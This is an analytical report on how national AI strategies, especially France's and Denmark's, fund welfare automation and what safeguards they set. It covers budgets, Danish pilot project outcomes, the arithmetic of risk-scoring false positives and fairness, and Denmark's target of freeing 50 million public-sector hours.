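# Welfare Automation in National AI Strategies: What Governments Fund and What Safeguards They Set

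## National AI strategies and the kinds of automation used in welfare

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets aims for artificial intelligence across a country, sometimes with a budget. Canada published the first in 2017, Finland wrote one the same year, and Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom followed in 2018. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy states, reports that 51 countries had a strategy by May 2023. Governments commonly hope that AI will make public services cheaper and faster. Welfare administration, the work of deciding, paying and checking benefits and social services, is an obvious place to look for savings because it handles huge numbers of similar cases under written rules.

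*Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) reports that national AI strategies usually diagnose where the country stands, then set out actions on research, education, digital infrastructure, regulation and particular sectors. Priorities vary. Canada put academic excellence first, while Germany prioritized technological sovereignty and Finland prioritized education and AI services for public administration. Most governments state aspirations without a roadmap for carrying them out or a way to track progress. Within the EU, only Finland, France and Hungary had set indicators for judging the results.

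The ministry in charge of a national AI strategy is seldom the one that pays benefits. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has the main responsibility, according to the OECD's policy database. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) covers twelve countries, including Albania and Switzerland, whose state auditors used a shared list of questions. A digital government authority led the work in four countries and a regional development authority in two, while three relied mainly on committees drawn from several ministries. Two of the twelve included a labour ministry among the bodies involved, and the auditors listed no social affairs ministry.

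National AI strategies also do not usually come with a budget. Only five of the eleven countries that answered the auditors' question had a clearly defined AI budget. In many of the others, AI funding was part of digital, IT or sector programmes, ordinary departmental budgets or EU funds, which the auditors concluded makes it hard to see what a country spends. Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada did not take part in the audit, so its figures show a common practice among governments but are not evidence about those six.

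### From pledge to payment

A pledge is a sum or result that a government announces, whether or not a budget provides for it yet. An allocation is a sum set aside in an adopted budget or funding agreement. Spending is money that has been paid out. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's state auditors, the Cour des comptes, traces one sum from pledge to spending and shows how much the three amounts can differ.

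In November 2021 the French government announced a second phase of its AI strategy worth €2.1 billion. The state was to provide €1.5 billion of this, but its share then shrank at every stage.

| Stage | State money | Share of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge, November 2021 | €1,500m | 100% |
| Allocation within the France 2030 investment plan | €1,055m | 70% |
| Commitments to projects by 30 June 2025 | €830m | 55% |
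| Payments by 30 June 2025 | €289m | 19% |

The auditors give the spending rate as 35%, which is the €289 million in payments divided by commitments. Dividing the same payments by the allocation gives 27%. Both percentages are correct, so a spending rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is stated.

Part of the gap arose because ministers moved money around within France 2030 in 2023, both under budget pressure and to fund generative AI, which nobody had planned for in 2021. Much of the rest came from slow starts. The largest scheme, a set of university research centres called IA Clusters, lost a fifth of its funding, and the state made its first commitments to it only at the end of 2024, three years after the announcement. Very little of this concerned public services. Two thirds of the allocation went to higher education and research, and none of its four priorities was public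 administration, which the Cour des comptes judged to be lagging overall.

The French government financed most of the first phase of its AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, by redeploying money from ministries' existing programmes and drawing on older funds, including one for transforming public services. Money from an older fund appears in both that fund's total and the AI strategy's, so adding the two totals counts it twice. When the auditors asked for consistent figures, officials had great difficulty reconstructing them, largely because they struggled to identify which part of the general funding belonged to AI.

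Some totals also overstate public spending because they include private money. The EU's investment targets of €20 billion for 2018–2020 and €20 billion a year after that combine public and business investment. The European Commission's own planned contribution was €1.5 billion for 2018–2020 and €1 billion a year after that, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition* (2024). Annual figures can also be inconsistent. The OECD's database entry for the French strategy estimates spending at €500 million a year, whereas the €1,055 million allocated for 2023–2025 works out at about €350 million a year.

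The French state has announced new funding before paying out its earlier pledges. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the French minister for AI, Valentin cited the auditors' findings alongside two new pledges: €109 billion announced at the Paris summit in February 2025, and a further €655 million through France 2030 announced in June 2026. It is unclear from the second figure alone whether the money adds to France 2030 or comes out of the €54 billion already promised for that plan.

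### Where software enters a benefit case

A benefit case begins with an application, in which a person gives the agency facts and documents. The next step is assessment, in which a person or computer system compares the facts with the law, followed by payment. The agency may later check whether the claim was correct, a step called control. A claimant who disputes a decision can appeal.

**Rule-based automation** is used mainly for assessment and payment. People write the rules, such as a benefit formula, and the software applies them to the facts of a case to produce an entitlement, a refusal or an amount. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes a system in Catalonia as one of its three cases. A regional law of 2015 obliges energy companies to maintain a basic supply to vulnerable households that cannot pay. Proving that a household qualified used to take five exchanges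 of data, three rounds of consent and a manual assessment, and by one estimate more than half of eligible households missed out. Now the company sends the municipality a monthly list of customers in arrears, and a civil servant uploads it. The software fetches data on each household from other public bodies, checks it against fixed rules that always give the same result for the same facts, and produces a pre-filled report for the company. The process cannot yet be fully automated because the law requires household members to consent before the municipality can see some of their data.

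A rule-based system makes an automated decision if its output takes effect without meaningful human involvement, and provides decision support if an official formally decides using that output. Either way, the people who wrote the rules settled most of the matter in advance, and a clear rule can still treat people unfairly. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral but may exclude women who have taken maternity leave. Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm without machine learning, using a simple averaging formula to raise debts against benefit recipients.

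Welfare automation predates national AI strategies. Rystrøm and colleagues treat benefit administration as the standard example of software with hand-written rules. They cite work by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis from 2002, fifteen years before Canada's strategy, on how such systems move discretion from individual officials into code. Agencies paid for much of this automation as ordinary IT. A country can therefore have a heavily automated welfare system that its AI strategy doesn't mention, and a search of strategies alone would miss some of the systems that matter most to claimants.

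**Risk scoring** ranks people or claims by the estimated chance of error or fraud, so that an agency can choose whom to check. Agencies use it mainly in the control step. Developers usually train a model on past cases whose outcome the agency knows, and the model then scores new claims. According to the OECD, South Korea's health insurer uses data on care and claims to predict which healthcare facilities are likely to have submitted fraudulent claims, and investigators then follow up. Canada used a related method at an earlier step during the pandemic. A model predicted how recalculating old unemployment insurance claims would turn out, so that officers had fewer of them to review. An official normally decides what to do about a flagged case, but the agency determines how many people will have to explain themselves when it chooses the score above which it flags a claim.

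**Generative assistants** are language-model tools that turn text or speech into draft notes, summaries or replies for staff or the public. They can help at any step that involves reading or writing, from an applicant's first question to the reply to an appeal. The US Department of Health and Human Services lists summarising documents and drafting content among its uses of AI. The official who signs the letter remains responsible for the decision. The risk is harder to notice than with a score, because if a summary leaves out a fact that favours the claimant, the official may never know it was in the file. Some chatbots are not generative. The Canada Revenue Agency's existing one can only match questions to answers on a fixed set of topics, and Norway's welfare administration already had an assistant handling about 2,000 requests a day before the pandemic.

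Some of the best-documented tools handle paperwork and don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, uses image recognition and classification models to read and route the documents that people attach to applications. The models make no benefit decisions. In 2024 they processed more than 16 million attachments and saved an estimated 38 person-years, according to the OECD. With a working year of 1,600 hours, that is about 14 seconds per attachment. Germany's employment agency has a tool that extracts job titles, contract types and pay scales from employers' adverts and gives each item a confidence score. Staff then accept, change or reject each item. The agency estimates that the tool cuts the time for this task, previously over ten minutes, by more than 60%. For 100,000 adverts a year, and assuming every office used the tool, the saving would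 be roughly 10,000 hours, or the annual hours of six full-time employees. Each of these figures covers one tool in one agency, so neither is directly comparable with a government-wide target, but they give a sense of how many such tools Denmark would need for its target of 30,000 full-time posts.

### The arithmetic of flagging

A fairly good risk-scoring model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, 2% of which are incorrect, and its model catches 60% of the incorrect claims but also flags 5% of the correct ones. The model would flag 1,200 incorrect claims and 4,900 correct ones, so about 80% of the flagged claims would be correct.

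| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,100 | 93,900 | 100,000 |

The 4,900 are false positives, correct claims that the system wrongly flags as suspect. They make up about 80% of all flags. The system flags only a small share of correct claims, but there are 49 correct claims for every wrong one, so the false positives easily outnumber the wrong claims it catches.

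Precision is the share of flags that are right:

precision = wrong claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged = 1,200 ÷ 6,100 ≈ 20%

The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the system flags:

false positive rate = correct claims flagged ÷ all correct claims = 4,900 ÷ 98,000 = 5%

The two have different denominators, and an agency that wants to look good will be tempted to quote the 5%. Precision also depends on how common errors are. If b is the share of claims that are wrong, r the share of wrong claims that the model catches and f the false positive rate, then

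precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

The same model's precision rises to 57% if 10% of claims are wrong and falls below 6% if only 0.5% are. A model tested on suspicious cases, where errors are common, will therefore look far more precise than it is on ordinary claimants.

The model still finds about ten times as many wrong claims as random selection would, since staff who picked 6,100 claims at random would expect to find 122 wrong ones. Whether that justifies 4,900 false alarms depends on what the agency does with a flagged claim, a point the OECD makes about predictive tools in general. If a caseworker spends ten minutes on each file and closes it, the false alarms take up about 800 hours of staff time and most claimants never notice. If the agency stops payment until the claimant proves the claim was right, 4,900 people entitled to their money go without it. Checking only flagged claims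 will reveal the model's precision, but to estimate the number of wrong claims it missed (800 here), staff must also check a random sample of the rest.

An average can hide who bears the false alarms. Suppose 20,000 of the 98,000 correct claims come from group A and 78,000 from group B, and the model flags 2,000 of the first and 2,900 of the second. The overall false positive rate is still 5%. The fairness measure is the gap between the groups:

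difference = false positive rate of A − false positive rate of B = 10% − 3.7% = 6.3 percentage points

An honest claimant in group A is thus almost three times as likely to come under suspicion as an honest claimant in group B.

Closing that gap does not make the system fair by every measure. Suppose the model now catches 60% of wrong claims and flags 5% of correct ones in both groups, but 5% of claims in group A are wrong and only 1% in group B. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are actually wrong, is then 39% for A and 11% for B, so a flag in B is much more likely to be false. Adjusting the model to equalise precision would create a gap in the error rates instead. An official has to choose which measure matters, and the agency needs to know or estimate who belongs to which group to compute any of them.

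### What to ask of each country

The six countries have different laws and agencies, but the same questions apply to all of them. What does the government fund, and is the figure a pledge, an allocation or money spent? What saving does it promise, in which unit, and has anyone since measured the hours saved? The German agency's 60% saving is its own internal estimate, as are many of the savings that governments cite.

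The safeguards a government names may include a human check on decisions, an impact assessment before a system goes live, or a public register of the algorithms in use. The OECD chose its Catalan, German and Finnish cases partly because they had safeguards built in, but it found that none of the three institutions kept a public register of its AI systems. Evidence of the results for claimants and for the budget is often limited. EUROSAI found that governments often judge their AI projects by efficiency and give less attention to service quality or risk.

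## Denmark's 2019 strategy and its 40 pilot projects

In March 2019 the Danish Ministry of Finance and Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs published a *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. It had four focus areas: a responsible foundation for AI, more and better data, skills and new knowledge, and investment. Its 24 initiatives covered business as well as government. They included a free Danish language resource for companies building speech and text software, and a search for five public datasets to release.

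The ministries wanted public authorities to process cases faster. The short-term uses they listed included combating benefit fraud and supporting casework in employment services and at Udbetaling Danmark, the national authority that pays benefits.

The ethical principles were broad. The ministries wrote that an algorithm should meet the same requirements as an employee. It should treat people equally, use correct data and show no bias based on gender, disability or ethnic origin. AI was to supplement human decisions and never replace them, so a physician would still make the final diagnosis. Taken literally, this permits decision support but rules out automated decisions. The principles did not give any authority a legal basis, meaning a provision of law that permits it to process personal data in a given way. The government promised separate initiatives to clarify the law, but several pilot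 projects later ended because no legal basis was found for them.

### The money

A fact sheet, the Danish government's *Danish National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, gives three main sums.

| Sum | Purpose | Status in the fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| DKK 60m (€8m) | New initiatives | Allocated |
| DKK 200m (€26.8m) | A fund with municipalities and regions to test and spread new technology and digital welfare solutions | "Ambition" |
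| DKK 295m (€39.5m) | Research in new technological opportunities and digital technologies | Allocated |

Together they come to DKK 555 million, but that is a misleading figure for AI spending because more than a third was still a pledge and the research money was for digital technologies in general.

According to a status report by Digitaliseringsstyrelsen (2022), the government's digital agency, ministers agreed to create the fund in the economic agreement for 2020, one of the yearly deals they make with Danish Regions and with KL, the association of municipalities. The agency's English page, *Signature Projects Under the Danish National Uptake Fund for New Technologies*, dates the fund to 2019–2022 and counts 40 AI projects, but doesn't give the total funding. The European Commission links Danish investment in AI research and pilot projects to the Finance Acts, the state budgets, for 2019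 and 2020. Some of the pledged money was clearly provided, but none of these accounts shows whether the full DKK 200 million was. If it was, and all of it went to the 40 projects, each received DKK 5 million on average.

The fund paid only for development. A municipality that wanted to keep a tool running had to pay for it from its own budget, as the consultancy Deloitte noted in its evaluation of the projects (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekter*, 2024). Some project teams had not budgeted for running and retraining their models.

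### The welfare projects

The government called the pilots "signature projects". Half of the 40 went to the regions, which run the hospitals, and all of those were in health. The other 20 went to municipalities. None of the 40 was for calculating or paying cash benefits or for finding benefit fraud, although the strategy had listed fraud control as a short-term use. Udbetaling Danmark did not run any of them. The project closest to benefit casework was in Frederiksberg, where the municipality wanted more correct and uniform decisions about when to sanction unemployed people.

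Køge municipality tried to detect illness early among people who receive home care and nursing. Its model combined municipal care records with data from Sundhedsplatformen, a hospital record system, and flagged clients who were likely to be admitted to hospital within 30 days. Deloitte reports that the model could predict about half of admissions and that about 80% of its predictions were correct.

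This could mean that 80% of the model's flags are correct, or that 80% of all its predictions are correct, including predictions that a client will stay at home. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 clients will go into hospital, and the model identifies 50 of them. Under the first reading, it flags about 63 people, of whom about 13 are false alarms. Under the second, it misses 50 admissions and raises 150 false alarms, making 200 mistakes in total, and only a quarter of its flags are correct. A tool that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate by this second measure.

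The municipality of Køge could not deploy the model. The data protection authority regards such profiling as particularly intrusive, and the municipality found no Danish law that clearly allowed it. A flag would presumably have led to extra care for a client rather than a loss of money, but the model still ranked people using their health data.

Aarhus municipality's project aimed to develop a model that would assess the risk in each notification, a report in which a teacher, health worker or other person tells the municipality that they are worried about a child. To avoid profiling people, the project team used pseudonymised data from a single case system and did not link it with other systems. Caseworkers look in several systems, so the model had less information than they did. It also had to learn from past decisions that varied widely. The model performed too poorly to be useful, and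 the municipality ended the project. Deloitte counts this as a performance problem, but restricting the data as a legal precaution was part of the cause.

Two projects dealt with rehabilitation. In one, Aalborg and Rødovre municipalities trained a model to help assign people to rehabilitation courses by imitating caseworkers' decisions. Aalborg hoped to handle more cases with the same number of staff. Rødovre's data covered 2019 to 2022, and its practice had changed during that period, so the project team trained a separate model to find cases that needed review. A caseworker reclassified 432 of these to fit the new practice, and the team removed another 690 from the data. These changes help the model match caseworkers' current decisions more closely, but they can't show whether those decisions are right. The project was still in development in spring 2024. Aalborg reported that it couldn't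 use the model because there was no legal basis for doing so.

Aalborg also ran the other project, on "intelligent rehabilitation" and targeted services, which ended without being put into use. Municipalities reached different conclusions about whether it was lawful, Küçüksu and Olsen write in *AI i den offentlige sektor*, drawing on research by Laage-Thomsen and Ratner in *Kunstig intelligens i den offentlige forvaltning*. The data protection authority later found that Copenhagen had a legal basis to develop and train an algorithm for identifying people who need rehabilitation, but not to use it.

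None of the four employment projects ended up in use. Odense municipality wanted to help unemployed people find work sooner, and trained three of its job advisers as expert users who helped design the tool. Their colleagues liked the interface from the start of the trial, but the tool didn't go into regular use. In Frederiksberg, the municipality changed the scope of its sanctions project because of ethical concerns. A political agreement on early retirement then moved tasks between job centres and unemployment insurance funds, which undermined the original plan. Frequent rule changes are a general problem for machine learning in employment services, because past cases soon stop reflecting current law.

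### How the projects ended

Deloitte collected its data in spring 2024 for Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, KL and Danish Regions. By then 22 projects had finished, of which six were in operation and 16 had ended without coming into use.

| Field | In operation | Ended unused | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Social services and care | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Employment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Administration | 3 | 1 | 0 |
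| Technical services and environment | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Climate | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 16 | 18 |

Social services and employment are the fields closest to welfare administration. All nine of their projects had finished, and one was in operation.

Deloitte also asked the project teams what difficulties they had met. The most common was data (79%), followed by law (68%), resources (59%), the choice of task (56%), organisation (53%) and ethics (29%). These percentages are based on 34 replies covering 37 projects and include difficulties that teams overcame, so they do not rank the reasons projects ended. Among the 16 projects that ended unused, four teams named law as the main barrier, four said the tool did not perform well enough, and the other eight had problems with resources, data or organisation.

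The data problems were often ordinary. Much of a municipality's case data is in a supplier's system, and the municipality may have to pay to extract it. Syddjurs municipality wanted to analyse the steps in its employment cases, but much of the relevant information was free text, and the system did not record each action separately with a reliable timestamp.

Some teams relied on a provision of the Data Protection Act that allows data processing for research. The provision covers developing a model but not using it in daily work, so they would have needed a new legal basis once the tool was ready. Aarhus municipality reported that it could not get a clear answer from its own data protection officer, a law firm, KL or the government's digital agency.

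Deloitte found that the six projects in operation were generally in legally simpler areas. They used less sensitive data and did not support decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Roskilde has a telephone assistant that can answer about 800 questions and saves staff about 500 calls a month. Norddjurs sorts incoming mail with a tool that seven municipalities now use. Syddjurs developed software for deciding how many cars and bicycles a municipality needs, and Copenhagen automated steps in handling building applications. Sønderborg has a tool that finds information staff may need to withhold when someone requests access to documents.

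Sønderborg's other project, RefCase, fits this explanation less well. It helps caseworkers decide on applications for body-worn aids by highlighting diagnoses in the applicant's file and finding similar past cases. This work involves health data and a decision about what a person will receive. RefCase may have survived because it retrieves information for a caseworker and does not score the applicant, although Deloitte did not test this.

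All six teams reported greater efficiency, but only Copenhagen reported a staff saving, of five full-time equivalents. Registering a case there also took 18 minutes less on average. The staff saving came from seven software robots that use conventional automation. Copenhagen had planned to include machine learning but had to abandon it because of *Schrems II*, a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that restricted transfers of personal data to the United States. The evaluation's largest financial figure, DKK 150 million a year from better use of school buildings, is a forecast that assumes all 98 municipalities adopt the system.

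### Is 27% a poor result?

Of the 22 projects that have ended, six (27%) went into use. Küçüksu and Olsen cite this rate and describe a "digital graveyard" of AI systems that received millions in state support and never went into use. The rate rises to 32% if one leaves out three unused projects that continued as new signature projects, and falls to 23% if one does not count Copenhagen's robots as AI. The six make up 15% of all 40 projects, a share that could still rise to 60% if every ongoing project goes into operation. But 16 of the 18 ongoing projects are in health, and these will not change the result for social services and employment, where one project in nine went into use.

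The evaluation has no good outside benchmark. Deloitte compares the result only with the agency's own reviews of 2021 and 2022, which found a lower success rate. Deloitte says the rate improved because the projects had had more time and because the later rounds selected more mature applicants with tools that other authorities could adopt.

The government, KL and Danish Regions wanted the programme to teach them about the limits of AI as well as its uses, so a trial that showed a model predicted badly still served the programme's purpose. About 82% of the teams said they had gained skills and 79% said they understood the technology better, while 26% reported greater efficiency and 21% better service. The figures for learning are probably too high, because the teams were judging their own work for the bodies that had created the fund. Still, 27% is not obviously a bad rate for exploratory projects,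 most of which built their tools from scratch.

The projects that ended for lack of a legal basis are harder to defend. Municipalities could have found out whether the law would let them use a model without training it first, and many paid separately for much the same legal analysis. Only half of the teams agreed that they had examined their planned use well enough before starting. However, the data protection authority published its guidance on public-sector AI after the projects had begun, and the early teams had few precedents to follow. Køge municipality concluded from its project that the government's digitalisation strategies for health did not match existing law.

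## Denmark since 2024: the budget and the target of 30,000 full-time posts

The budget of Denmark's 2019 strategy ran to 2022. In December 2024 the Danish government published its *Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, which has four initiatives and a total budget of DKK 133.1 million (about €18 million) for 2024–2027. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, the government wanted to protect fundamental rights and Danish values, make Danish companies globally competitive and lead the world in using AI in the public sector. The sum is modest for such aims, given that the OECD lists DKK 187 million for the signature projects alone.

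### What the DKK 133.1 million pays for

Most of the money goes to research and language technology. The government set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society, which does research and advises authorities and companies. The government is also funding a platform for developing Danish language models and free access to Danish text for training them. The remaining initiative, the Digital Task Force for Artificial Intelligence, is a joint body of the government, KL and Danish Regions. It is meant to remove obstacles to AI in the public sector and spread tools that work.

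A cross-party digitalisation agreement from February 2024 supplied DKK 62.5 million of the total. Another DKK 40 million came from the research reserve, which parties in parliament divide up each year, and DKK 30.6 million came from the economic agreements with KL and Danish Regions.

| Initiative (DKK million) | Digitalisation agreement | Research reserve | Economic agreements | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
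| Centre for AI in Society | 20.7 | 30.0 | – | 50.7 | 38% |
| Language-model platform | 20.7 | 10.0 | – | 30.7 | 23% |
| Danish text data | 21.1 | – | – | 21.1 | 16% |
| Digital Task Force | – | – | 30.6 | 30.6 | 23% |
| Total | 62.5 | 40.0 | 30.6 | 133.1 | 100% |

Sources differ slightly on the figure for the digitalisation agreement. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (Digitaliseringsministeriet) gives DKK 61 million in an answer to parliament, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Dina Raabjerg (KF)*. A yearly price adjustment could explain the difference of about 2.5%.

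The Task Force gets DKK 30.6 million of the DKK 133.1 million total, or less than a quarter. The OECD lists the smaller figure in a table, but the key messages earlier in the same note give the total directly after describing the Task Force, so readers could mistake it for the Task Force's budget. The OECD also lists an extra DKK 10 million for buying public data as part of the total, but the parts would then add up to DKK 143.1 million.

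Finansministeriet's *Aktstykke nr. 78* (2024), a request from the Ministry of Finance to parliament, gives the Task Force DKK 10.2 million a year for 2025–2027, or DKK 30.6 million in total, plus DKK 3 million for 2024. The Task Force has a secretariat with staff on loan from ministries, KL and Danish Regions. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Præsentation af § 25 på FFL 26* (2025), an overview of the finance bill for 2026, lists DKK 10.4 million for the Task Force in each of 2026 and 2027 and nothing after that, so its funding may end long before its work does. The research centre had DKK 36.6 million in 2025 alone, more than the Task Force's planned budget for three years.

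Digitaliseringsministeriet (2024) did not ask parliament to release the 2024 money for the other initiatives until 2 December. It requested DKK 11 million: DKK 5 million for the centre, DKK 4.5 million for research and DKK 1.5 million for the government's digital agency.

None of the four initiatives is specifically for benefit casework. Better Danish language models could eventually help a benefit agency draft letters or summarise files, but the agency would still have to buy, test and run a tool that uses them.

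### The other sums

Separately from the DKK 133.1 million, the government, KL and Danish Regions allocated DKK 40.6 million to three projects that appear in *More time for what truly matters* (June 2025), a vision paper by the Digital Task Force for Artificial Intelligence. One helps hospitals find bone fractures. The other two, both in healthcare and elderly care, plan routes and schedules and turn speech into text. The three projects receive an average of DKK 13.5 million each, almost three times as much as a typical signature project.

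The Task Force's early pilots were also outside benefit administration. Slides from KL describe a test of automated documentation in elderly care and a chatbot that answers staff questions about personnel rules in the Region of Southern Denmark. The chatbot was meant to prepare for later ones aimed at the public.

The finance bill for 2026 also proposed a reserve of DKK 25 million a year until 2029 for rolling out AI in the public sector. This reserve could reach benefit agencies more easily than the other funding, because Digitaliseringsministeriet does not tie it to any field.

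| Sum | Years | Purpose | Status | Reserved for benefit casework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKK 133.1m | 2024–2027 | Strategic Approach | Allocated | None |
| DKK 3.0m | 2024 | Starting the Task Force | Allocated | None |
| DKK 40.6m | Not stated | Three health and elderly-care projects | Allocated | None |
| DKK 100m | 2026–2029 | Rolling out AI in the public sector | Proposed in the finance bill | None |
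| DKK 220m | 2026–2029 | Joint digitalisation strategy, mostly not AI | Allocated | None |

These sums are only part of Danish public spending on AI. A survey found AI projects worth over DKK 1 billion, with research and education making up the largest share. Benefit agencies can also pay for AI from their ordinary IT budgets.

The Task Force's membership may help explain its priorities. Seven ministries, including finance, justice, climate and foreign affairs, take part in its board and secretariat, but the employment and social affairs ministries do not. KL represents the municipalities, which handle many welfare cases. The expert group of 14 includes the chief IT officer of ATP, the pension institution that runs Udbetaling Danmark, and executives from a bank, a pension company and an energy company. The group has no member from an organisation for benefit claimants, although the Task Force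 held a meeting with civil society groups while preparing its vision.

### The digitalisation strategy for 2026–2029

In June 2025 the government, KL and Danish Regions also published a joint digitalisation strategy, *Sammen griber vi de digitale muligheder*. An annex to the municipal finance agreement for 2026 allocates it DKK 55 million a year for four years, although Larsen's *Denmark*, an English summary for an EU website updated in July 2026, lists the budget as unknown.

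Only one of the strategy's twelve initiatives is mainly about AI. Under it, the three parties will explore a digital assistant that answers questions about the whole public sector, so that people don't have to work out which authority is responsible. The parties have committed to developing and testing a common architecture, principles and standards for such assistants, but not to a finished product. They leave the large-scale use of AI to the Task Force.

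The other initiatives may matter more to benefit claimants. One will make it easier for relatives to act online on someone's behalf. Another will extend a digital consent service that Copenhagen's employment and integration administration began using in June 2025. Caseworkers there can ask for consent online, and claimants can find and withdraw consent they have given. The Danish government, Local Government Denmark (KL) and Danish Regions report that the service replaced paper forms and saved caseworkers time, but they do not say how much. The service is ordinary software, and it removes a step that an AI tool might otherwise have to speed up.

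The strategy also promises better data sharing for people who receive social support from several authorities, starting with children and young people in psychiatric care. In the North Jutland pilot, each authority could see whether another had an open case and whom to contact, which is much less intrusive than pooling the data to train a model.

### Fifty million hours

The Task Force's vision paper contains five goals. The most ambitious is for AI to free at least 50 million hours across the public sector by 2035, which the Digital Task Force for Artificial Intelligence equates with at least 30,000 full-time equivalents (FTEs). It expects to achieve a significant part of this by 2030. The conversion implies a working year of normal length:

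50,000,000 hours ÷ 30,000 FTEs ≈ 1,667 hours per FTE

The wording leaves open whether the 50 million hours are a yearly saving reached by 2035 or a total for the decade. The yearly reading is the natural one because the public debate is about 30,000 posts. A ten-year total would average 5 million hours a year, or 3,000 posts, which would be a far easier target to meet.

One tool gives a sense of scale. It has an estimated saving of 9,000 hours a year in a municipality of 90,000 people, or a tenth of an hour per resident. Suppose every municipality in a country of six million people used it equally well:

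0.1 hours × 6,000,000 people = 600,000 hours a year

600,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 1.2% of the target

This saving equals 360 full-time posts. To reach its target of 30,000, Denmark would need more than 80 tools that each save this much, all in use nationwide and with no overlap in the hours they save. It would need almost 800 tools like the one at Finland's Kela, which saves an estimated 38 person-years.

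The calculation is generous because it assumes that all municipalities adopt the tool and get the same benefit per resident. But it is too strict in other ways, because the target also covers hospitals and the state, which a municipal tool does not serve, and because AI systems in 2035 will probably be able to do much more than those available when the Task Force set its target. A few broad assistants used by most public employees could save more than dozens of narrow tools.

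The amount of administrative work in the public sector makes the target look less far-fetched. The Task Force cites a survey by Wilke and the Confederation of Danish Industry in which public employees estimated that administration and coordination take up more than 40% of their working time. That is about 667 hours of a 1,667-hour working year. Saving 50 million hours would mean cutting this work by about a tenth over ten years, across a public workforce of roughly 750,000 full-time posts. But the 40% is the employees' own estimate, and it includes coordination that people may want to keep.

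Saving hours also doesn't by itself free up posts. If 1,000 employees share the 9,000 hours that the municipal tool saves, each gains about 12 minutes a week. Those hours add up to more than five full-time posts, but a manager can't leave five posts vacant unless someone reorganises the work, and the employees may well spend the time on tasks they previously had to rush.

Authorities may use the freed hours to cover staff shortages, improve services or move money to other priorities, and the Task Force does not promise that every hour will become a budget saving. This is reasonable, but it makes the target harder to check. A municipality that handles the same cases with fewer staff will have a lower wage bill, but one that gives caseworkers more time per claimant needs other evidence that AI freed the time. The vision paper has no baseline or method for counting. The 2019 strategy had a similar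 weakness. According to the OECD, it had evaluations of individual projects but no central monitoring.

Some estimates are much higher. The Computerworld column *Vi måler AI i sparede årsværk* (2026) cites Netcompany Institute's estimate of a potential saving of up to 90,000 full-time posts. The institute shares its name with a large supplier of public IT systems. The column warns that politicians may count the savings before the technology works.

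### Running costs and the use of the savings

An authority gains less than a tool's gross saving, because staff must check the tool's output, and licences, maintenance and training cost money. In April 2025 Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, a member of parliament for the Socialist People's Party, asked how the government's estimates of AI's potential would account for such running costs and for the many changes in the law that AI would need. The minister for digital affairs replied in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF)* (Stage, 2025) that the parties would provide the necessary money through yearly budgets and economic agreements, but she gave neither a cost nor a method. The Task Force published its target of 50 million hours the following month.

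Bech-Nielsen had already asked in December 2024 whether "freeing labour" meant dismissals, and whether this would happen before or after any efficiency gains. Stage (2024) did not answer either question directly in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nilsen (SF)*. She said the parties would decide how to use the gains as they arose, for example in the yearly agreements, and would free as much of them as possible for political priorities.

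A municipality whose budget shrinks before a tool works has to find the money elsewhere. The Socialist People's Party, the Red-Green Alliance and the Alternative raised this concern when they voted against the Task Force's start-up money. In remarks printed with the request from Finansministeriet, they argued that the state should budget only for documented savings, and that the gains expected from digitalisation often come late or not at all. They feared that this would eventually reduce people's access to welfare. A majority of the Finance Committee approved the money.

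The government's agreements with KL require municipalities to cut administrative spending. *Aftale om kommunernes økonomi for 2026* (Regeringen og KL, 2025) sets a cut of DKK 250 million for 2026, and *Aftale om kommunernes økonomi for 2027* (Regeringen og KL, 2026) sets one of DKK 257 million for 2027. The increase matches the 2.7% rise in prices and wages that the parties expect for municipal services. Each municipality decides how to find its share.

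The government and KL linked these cuts to simpler rules, not to AI, in their agreement for 2026, which they concluded in May 2025, before the Task Force published its target. They estimated that changes already agreed would let municipalities free about DKK 500 million a year. They then listed 37 more changes, several of which concern benefits. Municipalities would keep data in benefit cases for four years instead of ten, and could obtain information about some claimants from their previous municipality without asking for consent. The state had also abolished a strict sanction for some recipients of cash assistance, because a study of municipal practice found the rules too complex to administer.

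Simplifying a rule can save the same time as a tool would, with no software to maintain. It can also affect later AI projects. For example, if municipalities delete benefit data after four years, they will have fewer old cases for training a model, though the remaining cases will be closer to current law.

Even if AI delivered the whole DKK 257 million cut for 2027, that would equal only about 500 full-time posts, less than 2% of the 30,000 target, assuming each post costs DKK 500,000. The cut is also less than 0.1% of the DKK 351.5 billion that municipalities may spend on services in 2027. That budget is growing by DKK 3.3 billion in real terms, so the two governments of 2025 and 2026 were cutting municipal administration while the overall service budget rose.

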